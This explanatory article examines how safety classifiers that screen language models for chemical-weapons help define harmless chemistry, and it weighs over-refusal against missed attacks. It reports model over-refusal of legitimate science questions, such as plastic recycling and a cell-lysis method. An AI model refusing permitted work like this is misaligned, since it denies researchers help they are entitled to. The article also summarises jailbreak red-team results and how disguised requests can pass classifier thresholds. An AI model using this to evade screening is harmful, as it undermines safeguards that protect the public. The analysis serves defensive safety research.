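# How safety classifiers for chemical weapons define harmless chemistry, and the trade-off with over-refusal

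## Chemical weapons, dual-use chemistry and the two errors a classifier can make

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that screens a large language model's conversations. It checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and decides whether to block. Developers use these classifiers to keep their models from helping anyone make a chemical weapon. They train some of them using a written document called a constitution, which lists what chemistry to block and what to allow. The list of allowed chemistry matters because toxic chemicals have ordinary uses, and many people ask about them for ordinary reasons.

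International law met the same difficulty long before language models existed, and its answer explains much of what a classifier can and cannot do.

### A weapon defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned these weapons since 1997, does not define them by naming substances. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW, which oversees the treaty, publishes its text. Article II counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon, and every precursor of one too, unless its holder intends it for "purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and it allows the exception only while the types and quantities fit the purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. A precursor is any reactant that takes part, at any stage, in producing one.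 (Munitions and equipment designed specifically for using such chemicals as weapons count as well, but they matter little here.)

The treaty permits the use of toxic chemicals for four kinds of purpose. The broadest is peaceful use in industry, agriculture, research, medicine and pharmacy. The others are protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, law enforcement (including domestic riot control), and military uses that do not involve poisoning an enemy.

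Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The OPCW's plain-language guide, *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, says that any chemical intended for weapons purposes is a chemical weapon, "regardless of whether it is specifically listed". *What is a chemical weapon?*, an explainer on the disarmament blog The Trench, points out that prohibition is the default and permitted use the exception, so the treaty already covers chemicals that nobody has yet made. The rule also means that the same drum of liquid can be a weapon or a raw material, depending on its intended use. A substance that has peaceful uses but can also serve as a weapon, or help to make one, is usually called dual-use. According to The Trench, most toxic chemicals are potentially dual-use.

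The Convention does have lists, three of them, called Schedules. They tell governments what to declare and inspectors what to check. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out the criteria for each:

- Schedule 1 is for chemicals with a history as weapons, or a high potential for such use, and with little or no permitted use.
- Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities.
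- Schedule 3 is for chemicals that have a weapons history, or pose some risk as agents or ingredients, and that industry may produce in large commercial quantities.

The annex adds that the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The Trench describes a common industrial chemical that appears on no Schedule, although armies used it in the First World War. The world produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, far too much for any inspection scheme, and the treaty's negotiators did not expect anyone to choose it as a weapon again. It still becomes a chemical weapon whenever someone releases it to hurt people. Governments disagree about how much weight the Schedules deserve. According to The Trench, Russia tends to stress them over the purpose criterion.

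### Lists as a stand-in for purpose

A classifier has less information than an inspector, who can compare a declaration with a factory, count the drums and ask where they are going. The classifier has only a few lines of text. Many people who ask a chemistry question give no reason, and the classifier cannot check the reasons that others give. The quantity, which is half of the treaty's test, may not be mentioned. So developers rely on what the text does contain, mainly the names of chemicals and the topic of the question.

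A stand-in of this sort errs in both directions. If a developer blocked every question that mentioned a scheduled chemical, the rule would stop a safety officer at a plant that makes a Schedule 3 product by the tonne, a customs official learning what to look for, and a medical student reading about the treatment of exposure, all of whom have purposes that the treaty permits. If the developer blocked only questions about making scheduled chemicals, the rule would let through questions about unscheduled ones, including any that a weapons maker had newly designed. Adding broad topics such as toxicity or synthesis would catch more of those questions, but it would also stop more students and plant chemists.

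The gap left by a narrow definition may be growing. In OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of fifteen experts, who met through 2025, found that AI tools for planning and predicting chemistry could help the organisation anticipate threats that the existing Schedules do not capture, but could also reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify a toxic chemical. The group wants governments to have a list of warning signs of AI misuse, and one sign it suggests is that someone acquires or synthesises scheduled or toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". That sign depends on the person's purpose, which a classifier mostly has no information about.

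The text of a chemistry question leaves its purpose unclear often enough that a benchmark now exists for such cases. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 laboratory chemistry questions that experts wrote so that each could support either legitimate research or harmful misuse. Scale AI, the data company that built the benchmark with input from US government specialists, tested more than thirty leading models on it. The models frequently identified questions as potentially dual-use but answered most of those anyway. Their ratings of how serious the danger was agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings.

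Not all of those answers should count as failures, because the questions are ambiguous by design and a graduate student whose experiment isn't working would want the answer. But the weak agreement with experts is a bad sign for classifiers too, since one built from a language model has to make the same sort of judgement from the same words.

### Why a model trained to refuse gets a second guard

Developers train language models to refuse many dangerous requests, but they add classifiers because users can get around this training with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model produce what it would otherwise refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's method, reports a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on Claude, the company's language model. Claude alone blocked 14% of them. Adding classifiers that read both the requests and the answers raised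 the figure above 95%. The 14% shows that the model's own refusals were weak protection against a determined user. It doesn't measure how the model handles a plain request for something forbidden, since Anthropic included many of the most effective attacks then known.

A classifier is also easier to change. When a new kind of attack appears, the developer can revise the constitution and retrain the classifier without changing the guarded model, whose conversations the classifier screens.

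A "constitution" here means the rules, written in ordinary language, from which a developer generates a classifier's training data, although developers also use the word for documents that set a model's general character. It lists harmful categories to block and harmless categories that the classifier must leave alone. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for many kinds of harm besides weapons, explains why a constitution includes both lists. A plain set of forbidden categories sorts examples but doesn't define where the forbidden part of a subject ends. A constitution has to define that boundary, so it also names legitimate contexts to preserve, such as high-level education and defensive analysis.

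To illustrate the constitution's two halves, Anthropic says it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. These requests differ by only one word, so a filter that blocked "mustard" would block both, and one that blocked "recipe" would block even more harmless requests. A classifier trained on examples of both kinds can learn to distinguish the condiment from the weapon despite the shared name.

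This example is easy because the product requested in the second recipe reveals the purpose. The DualChem questions are hard because no word in them reveals what the answer would be used for.

### The two errors and who pays for them

A classifier that decides what to block can make two kinds of error. It can flag something harmless, such as the cook's request for a mustard recipe, which is a false positive, or let something harmful through, which is a false negative. Over-refusal is the broader term for declining or blocking legitimate requests, whether the classifier does it or the guarded model does it on its own.

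A classifier can easily avoid all false negatives by blocking everything, or all false positives by blocking nothing. Anthropic's first prototype leaned towards blocking everything. In a two-month test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single jailbreak that would get all ten forbidden questions answered, and none found one. But the prototype also refused too many harmless queries and cost too much to run, and the company judged that it might not be practical to deploy.

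Anthropic then built a version that refused much less, and in February 2025 it opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight, one of them with a jailbreak that worked on every question. The lower refusal rate may partly explain this, but the questions and participants had also changed, and an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer counted, which is feedback a real attacker would not have.

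When dangerous questions are rare, even a classifier with a small error rate can block far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. In a hypothetical set of a million chemistry questions, ten of them dangerous, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless questions would block about 10,000 of them and catch at most ten dangerous ones. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how dangerous the ten are and who bears the consequences.

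A false negative puts members of the public at risk from a chemical weapon, though they took no part in the conversation that helped to make it. The developer may never learn that the conversation took place. An attack still requires much more than one answer that the classifier missed. Sehwag reports that people with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use chemistry tasks without a language model and about 48% with one. That is a real gain in answering questions, but it does not measure anyone's ability to obtain materials or to survive handling them.

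False positives affect students, teachers, chemists and clinicians doing ordinary work. Each loss is small, and the person affected notices it immediately.

Noever and McKee (2025) made an early complaint of this kind, now dated, in *Forbidden Science*. They said in February 2025 that they built a benchmark of scientific refusals because of an Anthropic restriction on discussing any chemical method that might help to recycle plastic. By their account, the stated reason was that the same chemicals could also harm the environment. They objected that the model refused the whole topic when it could have answered with a caution. They also give the best argument for some care here, imagining an innocent user who wants to dissolve plastic, follows a model's guidance and produces an unexpected toxic by-product.

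The complaint is weak evidence. Noever and McKee made it in their introduction, without a transcript or a model version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 73% of the prompts they tested, but 86% of the prompts concerned controlled substances and only 9% concerned chemicals useful for recycling plastic, so we can infer almost nothing about recycling from the overall rate. They also didn't say whether a classifier was involved. A constitution-trained classifier probably wasn't, because that same month Anthropic still described putting its method into production as a future step. The refusal more likely came from the model's own training. The episode does show what a topic-wide refusal looks like, and a classifier that infers a request's purpose from its topic can refuse in exactly the same way.

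Such complaints continue, although a prominent recent one concerns biology. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe asking several models in September 2026 about a laboratory method that breaks open human cells in patient samples to make microbes' genetic material easier to study. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor and four models whose weights anyone can download answered. A single prompt can't show how often such refusals happen, but Constantinides and Quick advise colleagues in fields that the classifier flags as risky to keep a backup model for when they are blocked.

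Some over-refusal comes from developers' choice of training data. In *The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a chemistry model that would decline to explain how to make illegal compounds. When they trained a language model only on illegal requests, it also learned to reject legitimate ones. To correct this, they balanced the training data with 633 legitimate and 633 illegal compounds. The model still let through only about 64% of the legitimate requests, while blocking about 96% of the illegal requests in plain text.

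Zhang and colleagues tested the model on the same compounds they had trained it on, so the first figure mostly measures how well it had learned a list of names. It doesn't measure how the model handles dangerous compounds missing from that list. Their scoring also marked an answer as blocked if it contained a word such as "toxic" or "hazardous". A correct answer with a sensible safety warning would therefore have counted as a refusal, so the second figure may make the model look worse than it was. The finding about one-sided training does not depend on either number. A system trained only on forbidden chemistry has no examples to show it where the forbidden part ends, and the harmless half of a constitution is meant to supply them.

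## What a published list of harmless chemistry contains

In January 2025, Anthropic published both halves of an example constitution in an appendix to the paper that introduced its classifiers. It had written the constitution for a test of classifiers that look only for chemical weapons information. The harmless half is much longer, and it lists expected topics such as soap, batteries and food packaging alongside unexpected ones such as making a sandwich, insider trading and planning an assassination.

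### What the harmful list covers

The harmful list covers any conversation about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering a Schedule 1 chemical, and any attempt to evade the controls on Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals. The last two entries are short and cover access to chemical laboratories and the location of chemical research.

Anthropic took the substances from the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out the Convention's main test, which is purpose. If a chemist at a defence laboratory asks how to make a small amount of a Schedule 1 chemical to test a gas mask, the question falls on the harmful list because it is about production, even though the treaty permits work on protection. The harmful list is also narrower than the treaty, since it doesn't mention Schedule 3 chemicals or toxic chemicals that appear on no Schedule.

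The list's narrowness matters less than it seems to, because the classifier's decision also depends on a fixed instruction. Anthropic wraps this instruction around each conversation before the classifier that reads users' requests judges it. The instruction is to decide whether anything in the conversation could be useful for causing "widespread harm via chemical weapons", with no mention of the Schedules, and to avoid being "too overzealous". This test is wider than the definition behind the training examples, which is tied to the Schedules. The published text doesn't make clear which one the classifier follows when they conflict.

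### Three groups of harmless things

Anthropic's harmless list has three columns: harmless chemistry, harmful topics other than chemistry, and harmless topics other than chemistry. The harmful list covers the remaining category, harmful chemistry, which is the only one the classifier should flag.

The harmless chemistry column starts with common medicines and their uses, the properties and safe storage of household chemicals, cleaning products, cosmetics, cooking and baking. It then lists water purification, wastewater treatment, food preservation, soil, metallurgy, plastics, adhesives, perfumes, paints, photography and the colours of fireworks. Some entries cover laboratory topics, such as safety protocols, high-school procedures and the principles behind chromatography and spectroscopy, which are techniques for separating and identifying substances.

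The classifier can learn from these examples that chemical vocabulary is not evidence of harm. If all its chemistry examples came from the harmful list, it could do well in training by flagging any text that mentioned a reaction or a solvent. Zhang and colleagues saw much the same problem before they balanced their training data.

Almost every entry in the harmless list starts with a verb such as "explaining", "describing" or "discussing", while the harmful list is about actions like buying, making, preparing and releasing. The harmless list therefore covers accounts of how something works more clearly than instructions for doing it. Recycling, the subject of Noever and McKee's complaint, is an example. The entry "describing the chemical processes involved in recycling" plainly covers a pupil who asks how recycling works, but it less clearly covers an engineer who wants a working method for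 dissolving a particular plastic.

One column of the list contains harmful things that are not chemistry, including fraud, hacking, counterfeit money, bomb-making and school shootings. They are listed as harmless because the label refers only to chemical weapons. Anthropic built these classifiers for that one kind of danger and did not train them to catch others, such as planning a bank robbery. If someone asks for help with a phishing scam, the model that the classifiers guard should still refuse because of its own training.

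What the classifier can learn from this column is that a sinister request is not necessarily a chemical one. This is harder than it sounds, because language models arrive with habits. Anthropic found that its classifiers worked best when it built them from a model that had not yet had any safety training. It suggests that a safety-trained model may treat all talk of explosives as harmful, whereas the constitution asks for a finer distinction. (Explosives are chemistry, of course, so the heading of this column is loose. What its entries have in common is that none of them is a chemical weapon.)

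The column of harmless topics outside chemistry is the most varied, covering gardening advice, workout plans, string theory, film reviews, marketing, sleep and sandwiches. Most of what people ask a chatbot belongs in this column. When Anthropic removed each group of examples in turn and retrained, the classifiers got worse every time, so even these seemingly easy examples were useful.

### The same verbs with different objects

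Some entries, such as "purification of natural gas" and "developing release systems for a computer program", make sense only when read beside the harmful list, which uses the same words about weapons. Anthropic seems to have gone through the harmful list and found an innocent use, or at least a non-chemical one, for much of its wording.

| Part of the harmful list | Entries on the harmless list with similar wording |
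|---|---|
| Acquisition | Ordering a product on Amazon |
| Production | Scaling up production of agriculture; purification of natural gas; synthesizing nanomaterials |
| Formulation | Increasing concentration when working |
| Delivery | Developing release systems for a computer program; developing targeting systems for assassination |
| Evading controls | Circumventing export controls for animals; evading controls for obtaining plants |
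| Laboratories and research | Accessing a college laboratory; describing ongoing research on cancer treatments |

The entry about concentration is a pun on the chemical term and refers to paying attention at one's desk. The entries on assassination, animals and plants come from the column of harmful things, so the technique works on both the harmless and harmful sides of the grid. Smugglers of rare animals and of scheduled chemicals both want to evade export controls, but only the chemicals should trigger this classifier.

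The two requests here share a verb, so the classifier has to evaluate the verb together with its object. Anthropic's example of mustard and mustard gas is similar, except that its two requests share a noun.

These contrasts, such as farming versus weapons production, are easy to draw. A classifier could get all of them right and still misclassify a request from a pharmaceutical company that wants to scale up production of a new drug, because the request uses the same verb as one about weapons and also concerns a biologically active chemical. The closest pair in the table, about laboratories, shows how hard these entries are to write. A college laboratory may well be a chemical laboratory, so a chemistry student who asks how to book time in one fits an entry on the harmless list and also a literal reading of an entry on the harmful list.

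### Limits by level

Other entries depend on how much detail the answer contains. The list counts laboratory procedures as harmless at "high-school level" and common acids and bases as harmless in "general overviews". The classifier should also let through "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons".

The entry for basic information about chemical weapons probably prevents more over-refusal than any other on the harmless list. The harmful list covers "any conversation" about producing or delivering a Schedule 1 chemical, and much history and news touches on those subjects. A pupil may need to write that a country once produced nerve agents, and a journalist may need to explain in a sentence what a nerve agent is. Without that exception, examples generated from the harmful list could easily include requests like these.

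The constitution doesn't define "basic" or "vague", or give examples of either. A language model writes the training examples from these phrases, so in practice its output determines how much detail is too much. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether naming the family of chemicals an agent belongs to is basic or already too specific.

"High-school level" is a firmer standard because schools have syllabuses, but difficulty is a poor guide to danger. Most advanced chemistry has no connection with weapons. For example, a doctoral student may study the structure of a protein or the behaviour of a battery electrode, which is harmless work far above school level. If the list of harmless chemistry covers school topics but little beyond them, the classifier may flag questions simply because they are advanced.

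Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged graduate-level chemistry questions far more often than easier exam questions. Anthropic attributes this to the classifiers not understanding difficult chemistry well enough, and it found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors. This probably explains much of the difference. The wording of the list may also contribute, since Anthropic reports from preliminary experiments that it could reduce false positives by adding harmless categories that an earlier classifier had tended to refuse.

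### The chemistry on neither list

The harmful list covers topics close to weapons work, while the harmless list mostly covers the chemistry of cooking, school lessons and general-interest articles. A few harmless entries, such as metallurgy and common industrial processes, go further, but they cover the chemistry "behind" a subject rather than its practice. Most of what chemists do at universities and in companies falls in the gap between the two lists, as do toxicology, decontamination and verification of the Convention.

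Using the lists' wording to sort some ordinary questions and two plainly forbidden ones shows how large the gap is.

| Question | Where it falls | Nearest entry or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Why does salt keep meat from spoiling? | Named harmless | Food preservation |
| How should I store bleach at home? | Named harmless | Handling and storage of everyday chemicals |
| How does a town make river water safe to drink? | Named harmless | Water purification |
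| What is a nerve agent, in one sentence? | Named harmless | Very basic information about chemical weapons |
| How do I make a Schedule 1 chemical? | Named harmful | Production |
| How can I buy a Schedule 2 chemical without the supplier's checks? | Named harmful | Evading controls |
| How can I improve the yield of this step in a drug synthesis? | Not named | Professional chemistry |
| How does an antidote to nerve agent poisoning work in the body? | Not named | Toxicology; "common medications" comes closest |
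| How should paramedics clean a patient after a chemical spill? | Not named | Decontamination |
| What records will an OPCW inspector want to see at our Schedule 3 plant? | Not named | Treaty verification |

The table sorts the questions only by whether the constitution names their subjects. A trained classifier might well allow all four questions on unnamed subjects, because it generalises from its training examples, which include a large pool of ordinary conversations as well as those generated from the lists. But it might block some of the four. Readers can't tell from the constitution which will happen, because it contains no decision by the developer about those subjects.

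The harmless list covers some of the Convention's permitted purposes better than others. Peaceful uses in industry, farming, research and medicine are well represented, at least at an introductory level. The list has almost nothing on protection against toxic chemicals beyond laboratory safety protocols and the careful storage of everyday products. For law enforcement, it has an entry on forensic science. Emergency planners, hospital toxicologists and inspectors, who work to limit the harm that chemical weapons do, are therefore among the people the list covers least. They also have to use the vocabulary of the harmful list more than almost anyone else, because their work requires them to discuss chemical agents.

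Anthropic may have had reasons to leave a gap. No list can name every branch of chemistry, and a classifier that generalises well needs only enough examples to distinguish harmful chemistry from harmless chemistry. Anthropic also advises keeping examples meant to be benign away from the boundary, where they can make the training data noisy. Some of the chemistry the list doesn't name is dual-use, so a developer might prefer to judge those cases individually.

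Still, the gap includes most of the questions that are hard to judge and most of the people who would be harmed by a wrong judgement. Refusing a question about salting meat does little harm, because the person can look in a cookbook. The published list therefore protects cooks and school pupils from wrongful refusals much better than it protects working chemists.

### A research example

Anthropic wrote the list for classifiers that guarded a 2024 version of Claude in automated tests, so it doesn't describe what Claude users encounter today. The paper doesn't print the earlier prototype's constitution, which covered weapons of mass destruction more broadly. It's also unclear how much of a harmless list the prototype had, because the paper describes the later improvement in one place as substantially expanding the harmless constitution and in another as explicitly including one.

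Anthropic published the list before it had put the method into production. By January 2026 it was describing a production-grade successor, and it rewrote its boundary during 2026. The appendix is therefore good evidence of how a developer writes such a document, but not a reliable guide to whether Claude will answer a particular question now.

### What other developers publish

OpenAI takes a different approach in its *Model Spec* (2025), which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version forbids detailed, actionable steps for creating, obtaining or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and strategic insights that could make harm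 more likely.

This rule limits the level of detail, as Anthropic's entry on "very basic or vague" information does, but OpenAI applies it to every dual-use subject. In OpenAI's example, the model may describe an illegal drug in general terms, including its chemical components and dangers, but may not give a recipe with exact quantities, temperatures or durations. The ban on recipes applies whatever the user's reason for asking, including historical interest.

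Such a rule has an advantage over a list of topics because it also covers subjects that nobody thought to name. A question about decontamination or how an antidote works would get a factual reply. But professionals often need the details that the rule removes. A process chemist routinely asks about quantities, temperatures and durations, and the model must judge whether those numbers could add to the risk of harm.

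OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and it accepts that some useful answers can be misused. For example, it wants a model to give a shopkeeper a list of common shoplifting methods to help prevent theft, although a thief could read the same list. The ban on weapons instructions makes no similar exception for defensive purposes.

The *Model Spec*, however, governs the model, and OpenAI's classifiers are based on other documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published in July, describes a two-stage screening system. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. If it is, a second model places the answer in what OpenAI calls a threat taxonomy and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes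 the same design.

OpenAI has not published the taxonomy. The two cards give the same three examples of restricted laboratory help in biology and chemistry: troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process. Only the last is clearly about chemistry in general, and neither card explains which processes count as restricted. OpenAI says in the September card that outsiders cannot access its internal safeguard policies through its products.

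OpenAI has a written policy. It gave the "exact policy wording" to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, for tests of GPT-5.6, though the reported results of those tests concern cybersecurity.

Published measurements don't fill the gap either. OpenAI treats biological and chemical risk as a single domain, but its figures for how often GPT-6 Astra refuses severe, dual-use and benign requests are for biology. Its July results on how many dangerous items the screening system catches cover biology and cybersecurity, not chemistry, so a chemist can't infer much from either set of figures.

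The rule for users is even broader than the rule for models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) ban developing, procuring or using weapons, including chemical ones. This restores something like the treaty's test of purpose, but it governs what people may do with the service and doesn't help classify a question about solvents.

Google DeepMind and xAI describe the danger at the level of whole domains. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (current version dated April 2026) sets capability levels for misuse, including CBRN misuse, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists CBRN information as one of four domains of severe risk. xAI reports in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it trained the model to refuse requests that lower the barriers to developing CBRN weapons, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) treats CBRN as a dual-use capability to assess before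 release.

If a developer only names a domain, the public can see what it worries about, but a toxicologist can't tell whether its classifier will allow a question about antidotes. That would take something closer to Anthropic's appendix, which also lists what counts as harmless.

A developer might keep its list of harmless chemistry private because the list would give attackers information about how a classifier had been trained. Similarly, OpenAI withholds parts of its safeguards report because the details could be useful to attackers. But if the list is private, outside chemists can't point out that it omits decontamination, for example, and they learn where the boundary lies only when a classifier blocks their legitimate work.

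## How the lists are turned into a trained classifier

Anthropic trained its classifiers on example questions and answers that another language model wrote from the entries in its two lists. The classifiers learn the boundary between harmful and harmless chemistry from these examples, so an entry such as "explaining the chemistry of food preservation and packaging" affects them only through the examples written from it.

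### From one entry to many examples

Anthropic generates the questions with a helpful-only model, a language model trained to be useful but not to refuse, because an ordinary model would refuse much of the harmful list. Anthropic hasn't published the questions, but the food entry might lead to questions about why salt keeps meat from spoiling and why manufacturers fill crisp packets with nitrogen. The same model then writes answers, because one of the two classifiers judges answers.

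Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or drifts off topic. Anthropic uses another language model to find and remove accidental refusals, and it calls this kind of filtering crucial, probably because refusals would carry misleading labels. A refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent contains nothing dangerous, but it would enter the training data as an example from the harmful list. A refusal to explain salting would replace a harmless example of food chemistry with text that contains no chemistry.

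Anthropic then makes varied copies of the remaining examples. It translates them, paraphrases them, changes the standing instructions that come before a conversation, rewrites the text in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines these changes. Each copy can keep its original label because the meaning stays the same. The question about salted meat might appear in Portuguese or in the middle of an elaborate role-play. If only the dangerous questions came in unusual forms, the classifier could learn to treat a foreign language or a role-play as evidence of harm.

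Anthropic made one exception, deciding that these classifiers should flag any attempt to communicate in cipher, whatever the message is about. They are supposed to block even an enciphered question about salted meat.

The last part of the training data is a fixed pool of ordinary harmless questions and answers. Anthropic had a contractor produce the questions and did not use its users' conversations. It left some details of the method out of the paper for security, and it does not give the size of the pool or the proportions of the mixture. It reports that more training data and more kinds of rewriting generally made the classifiers more robust.

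Each question takes its label from the entry behind it, so a question that strays from its entry can end up with the wrong label. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a stricter check for synthetic data. One language model writes arguments for the proposed label while a panel of other models judges the example over several rounds, and the example enters the training set only if the whole panel agrees. Otherwise, the generating model revises the example to address the objections and resubmits it. For chemistry, this check may be less reliable than it sounds, because Sehwag found that models' ratings of danger agree only weakly with experts' ratings.

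### The classifier that reads the question

Anthropic made its input classifier, which reads what the user writes, by further training (fine-tuning) a small version of Claude on the labelled examples. The fixed instruction around each conversation ends partway through a sentence about whether the dialogue was harmful, and the classifier predicts how the sentence continues. When the conversation is about salted meat, the correct continuation is that the dialogue was not harmful.

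Training the classifier to predict the next word may work well because language models are already trained to do that. Anthropic compared this method with adding a value head, a new final layer that outputs a number instead of a word. Word prediction did better for both classifiers, by a larger margin for the input classifier. Anthropic suggests three causes: a value head makes less use of what the model learned from ordinary text, its untrained parameters may overfit, and it works without a written description of the task.

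Anthropic still chose a value head for the output classifier because it simplifies scoring an answer while the guarded model is writing it.

### The classifier that reads the answer as it grows

Chatbots usually show an answer piece by piece. The output classifier produces a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. During training, Anthropic adjusts the classifier to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

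$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $t_{1:T}$ is the complete answer, $T$ tokens long, and $t_{1:T'}$ is its first $T'$ tokens.
- $y$ is the label of the complete answer, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.
- $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$ is the classifier's estimate, after $T'$ tokens, of the probability that the complete answer is harmful.
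- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}$ is binary cross-entropy, a penalty for wrong estimates. It equals $-\ln p$ for a harmful answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}$ is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. Keeping it in the sum helps to prevent overfitting, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

The answer about salted meat has the label 0. Each of its tokens adds about 0.11 to the sum if the classifier estimates a 10% chance of harm at that token, and about 2.3 if it estimates 90%.

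The estimate $p$ comes from the value head's raw output $z$, which the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts to a number between 0 and 1. Anthropic could have used the current value alone. But a high score can't be taken back once the system has stopped the answer, so it gradually moved to using the highest value so far:

$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = (1-\omega)\,\sigma\big(z(t_{1:T'})\big) + \omega \max_{s \le T'} \sigma\big(z(t_{1:s})\big)$$

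The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training.

This makes a large difference to the penalties on harmless answers. Suppose an answer about curing meat is 100 tokens long and scores 0.1 throughout, except at the tenth token, where it names a preservative and the score jumps to 0.9. If the penalty at each token depends on that token's own score, the penalties add up to about 13. If it depends on the highest score so far, the 0.9 also counts at every later token, and the total is about 210. Training therefore pushes the classifier strongly to keep its score low when a harmless answer mentions an alarming name. Anthropic didn't use the maximum from the start because the classifier would then learn only from the highest-scoring token in each example, which can make training unstable.

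A classifier that reads an answer while it is being generated might also stop it too late. To test this, Anthropic took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and, whenever the output classifier blocked one, cut it off at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. A language model judged that 117 of the shortened answers, or 1.17% of all the attempts, already contained harmful information.

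The loss can raise the score of harmless chemistry, because the label describes the complete answer and a harmful answer can begin harmlessly. Two answers might open with the same textbook paragraph on why a class of chemicals is toxic, but then one covers treating exposure and the other covers production. Training on both pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, although nothing in it is dangerous.

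In its 2026 successor, Anthropic addressed this with a different loss. It used the loss to train a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe's training data came from the same kind of constitution-based pipeline. For an answer at least $M$ tokens long, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

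Here $\bar z_t$ is the average of the probe's last $M$ raw scores up to token $t$, $w_t$ is the weight of that position, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight rises with the average score. Anthropic set $M$ to 16 and $\tau$ to 1, so a position whose average score is 3 counts about 400 times as much as one whose average is −3. The probe can therefore score the textbook paragraph as harmless in both answers while adding little to the training loss, but a confident false alarm in a harmless answer still adds a lot. Averaging also keeps a single odd token from setting off an alarm.

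With both changes, the probe stopped more attacks than with either one alone. It also flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers Anthropic compared it with. This is a less serious drawback in the production system because a flag from the probe leads to a second check, not directly to a refusal. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted combination of the two scores. This classifier checks each answer together with the question that prompted it, whereas the 2025 output classifier checked the answer alone.

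### Why a list of harmless things improves detection

To find out what the harmless list contributes, Anthropic retrained its 2025 classifiers without the examples generated from it. Robustness, the share of deliberate attempts that the classifiers stop, fell sharply. Anthropic says including the examples improved robustness by "over 40%", but doesn't make clear whether this is in percentage points or relative terms.

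The retrained classifiers were still trained on the contractor's pool of ordinary harmless conversations, which probably includes little about wastewater or metallurgy. The comparison therefore measures what the list adds to that pool. Anthropic doesn't mention replacing the examples it removed, so some of the drop may come from training on less data.

Removing any one of the list's three groups hurt the output classifier more than the input classifier, and no single group mattered most for both. Removing topics unrelated to chemistry, such as sandwiches and phishing scams, made a noticeable difference, which suggests that the list does more than teach the classifiers about harmless chemistry.

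Examples of harmless chemistry help a classifier catch dangerous requests because Anthropic sets the threshold by limiting the share of harmless conversations that the system may flag. Suppose a classifier has learned too little about harmless chemistry and gives some questions about food preservation and cleaning products scores of nearly 0.8. To stay within the limit, the developer has to set the threshold at 0.8, and a disguised request for a weapon that scores 0.6 gets through. If training on the harmless list brings the innocent questions below 0.3, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.3, and the classifier catches the disguised request, which still scores 0.6.

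In symbols, if $s$ is the score and $\alpha$ the limit, the developer picks the lowest threshold $\theta$ for which

$$P(s > \theta \mid \text{harmless}) \le \alpha,$$

and robustness is $P(s > \theta \mid \text{attack})$. Anything that lowers the scores of harmless questions allows a lower $\theta$, and a lower $\theta$ catches more attacks.

However, the lower threshold applies to everyone. If a process chemist's question scores 0.5 because nothing on the harmless list resembles it, the old threshold of 0.8 would have let it through and the new one of 0.3 blocks it. Training on the list may lower that question's score too, since classifiers generalise. But the limit protects only the kinds of questions the developer counts when setting it, and a general sample of chatbot conversations probably contains few from process chemists. A list that covers kitchen and classroom chemistry well could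 therefore cause more questions to be blocked in the professional chemistry it leaves out. Anthropic's ablations don't test for this.

### A starting point without safety training

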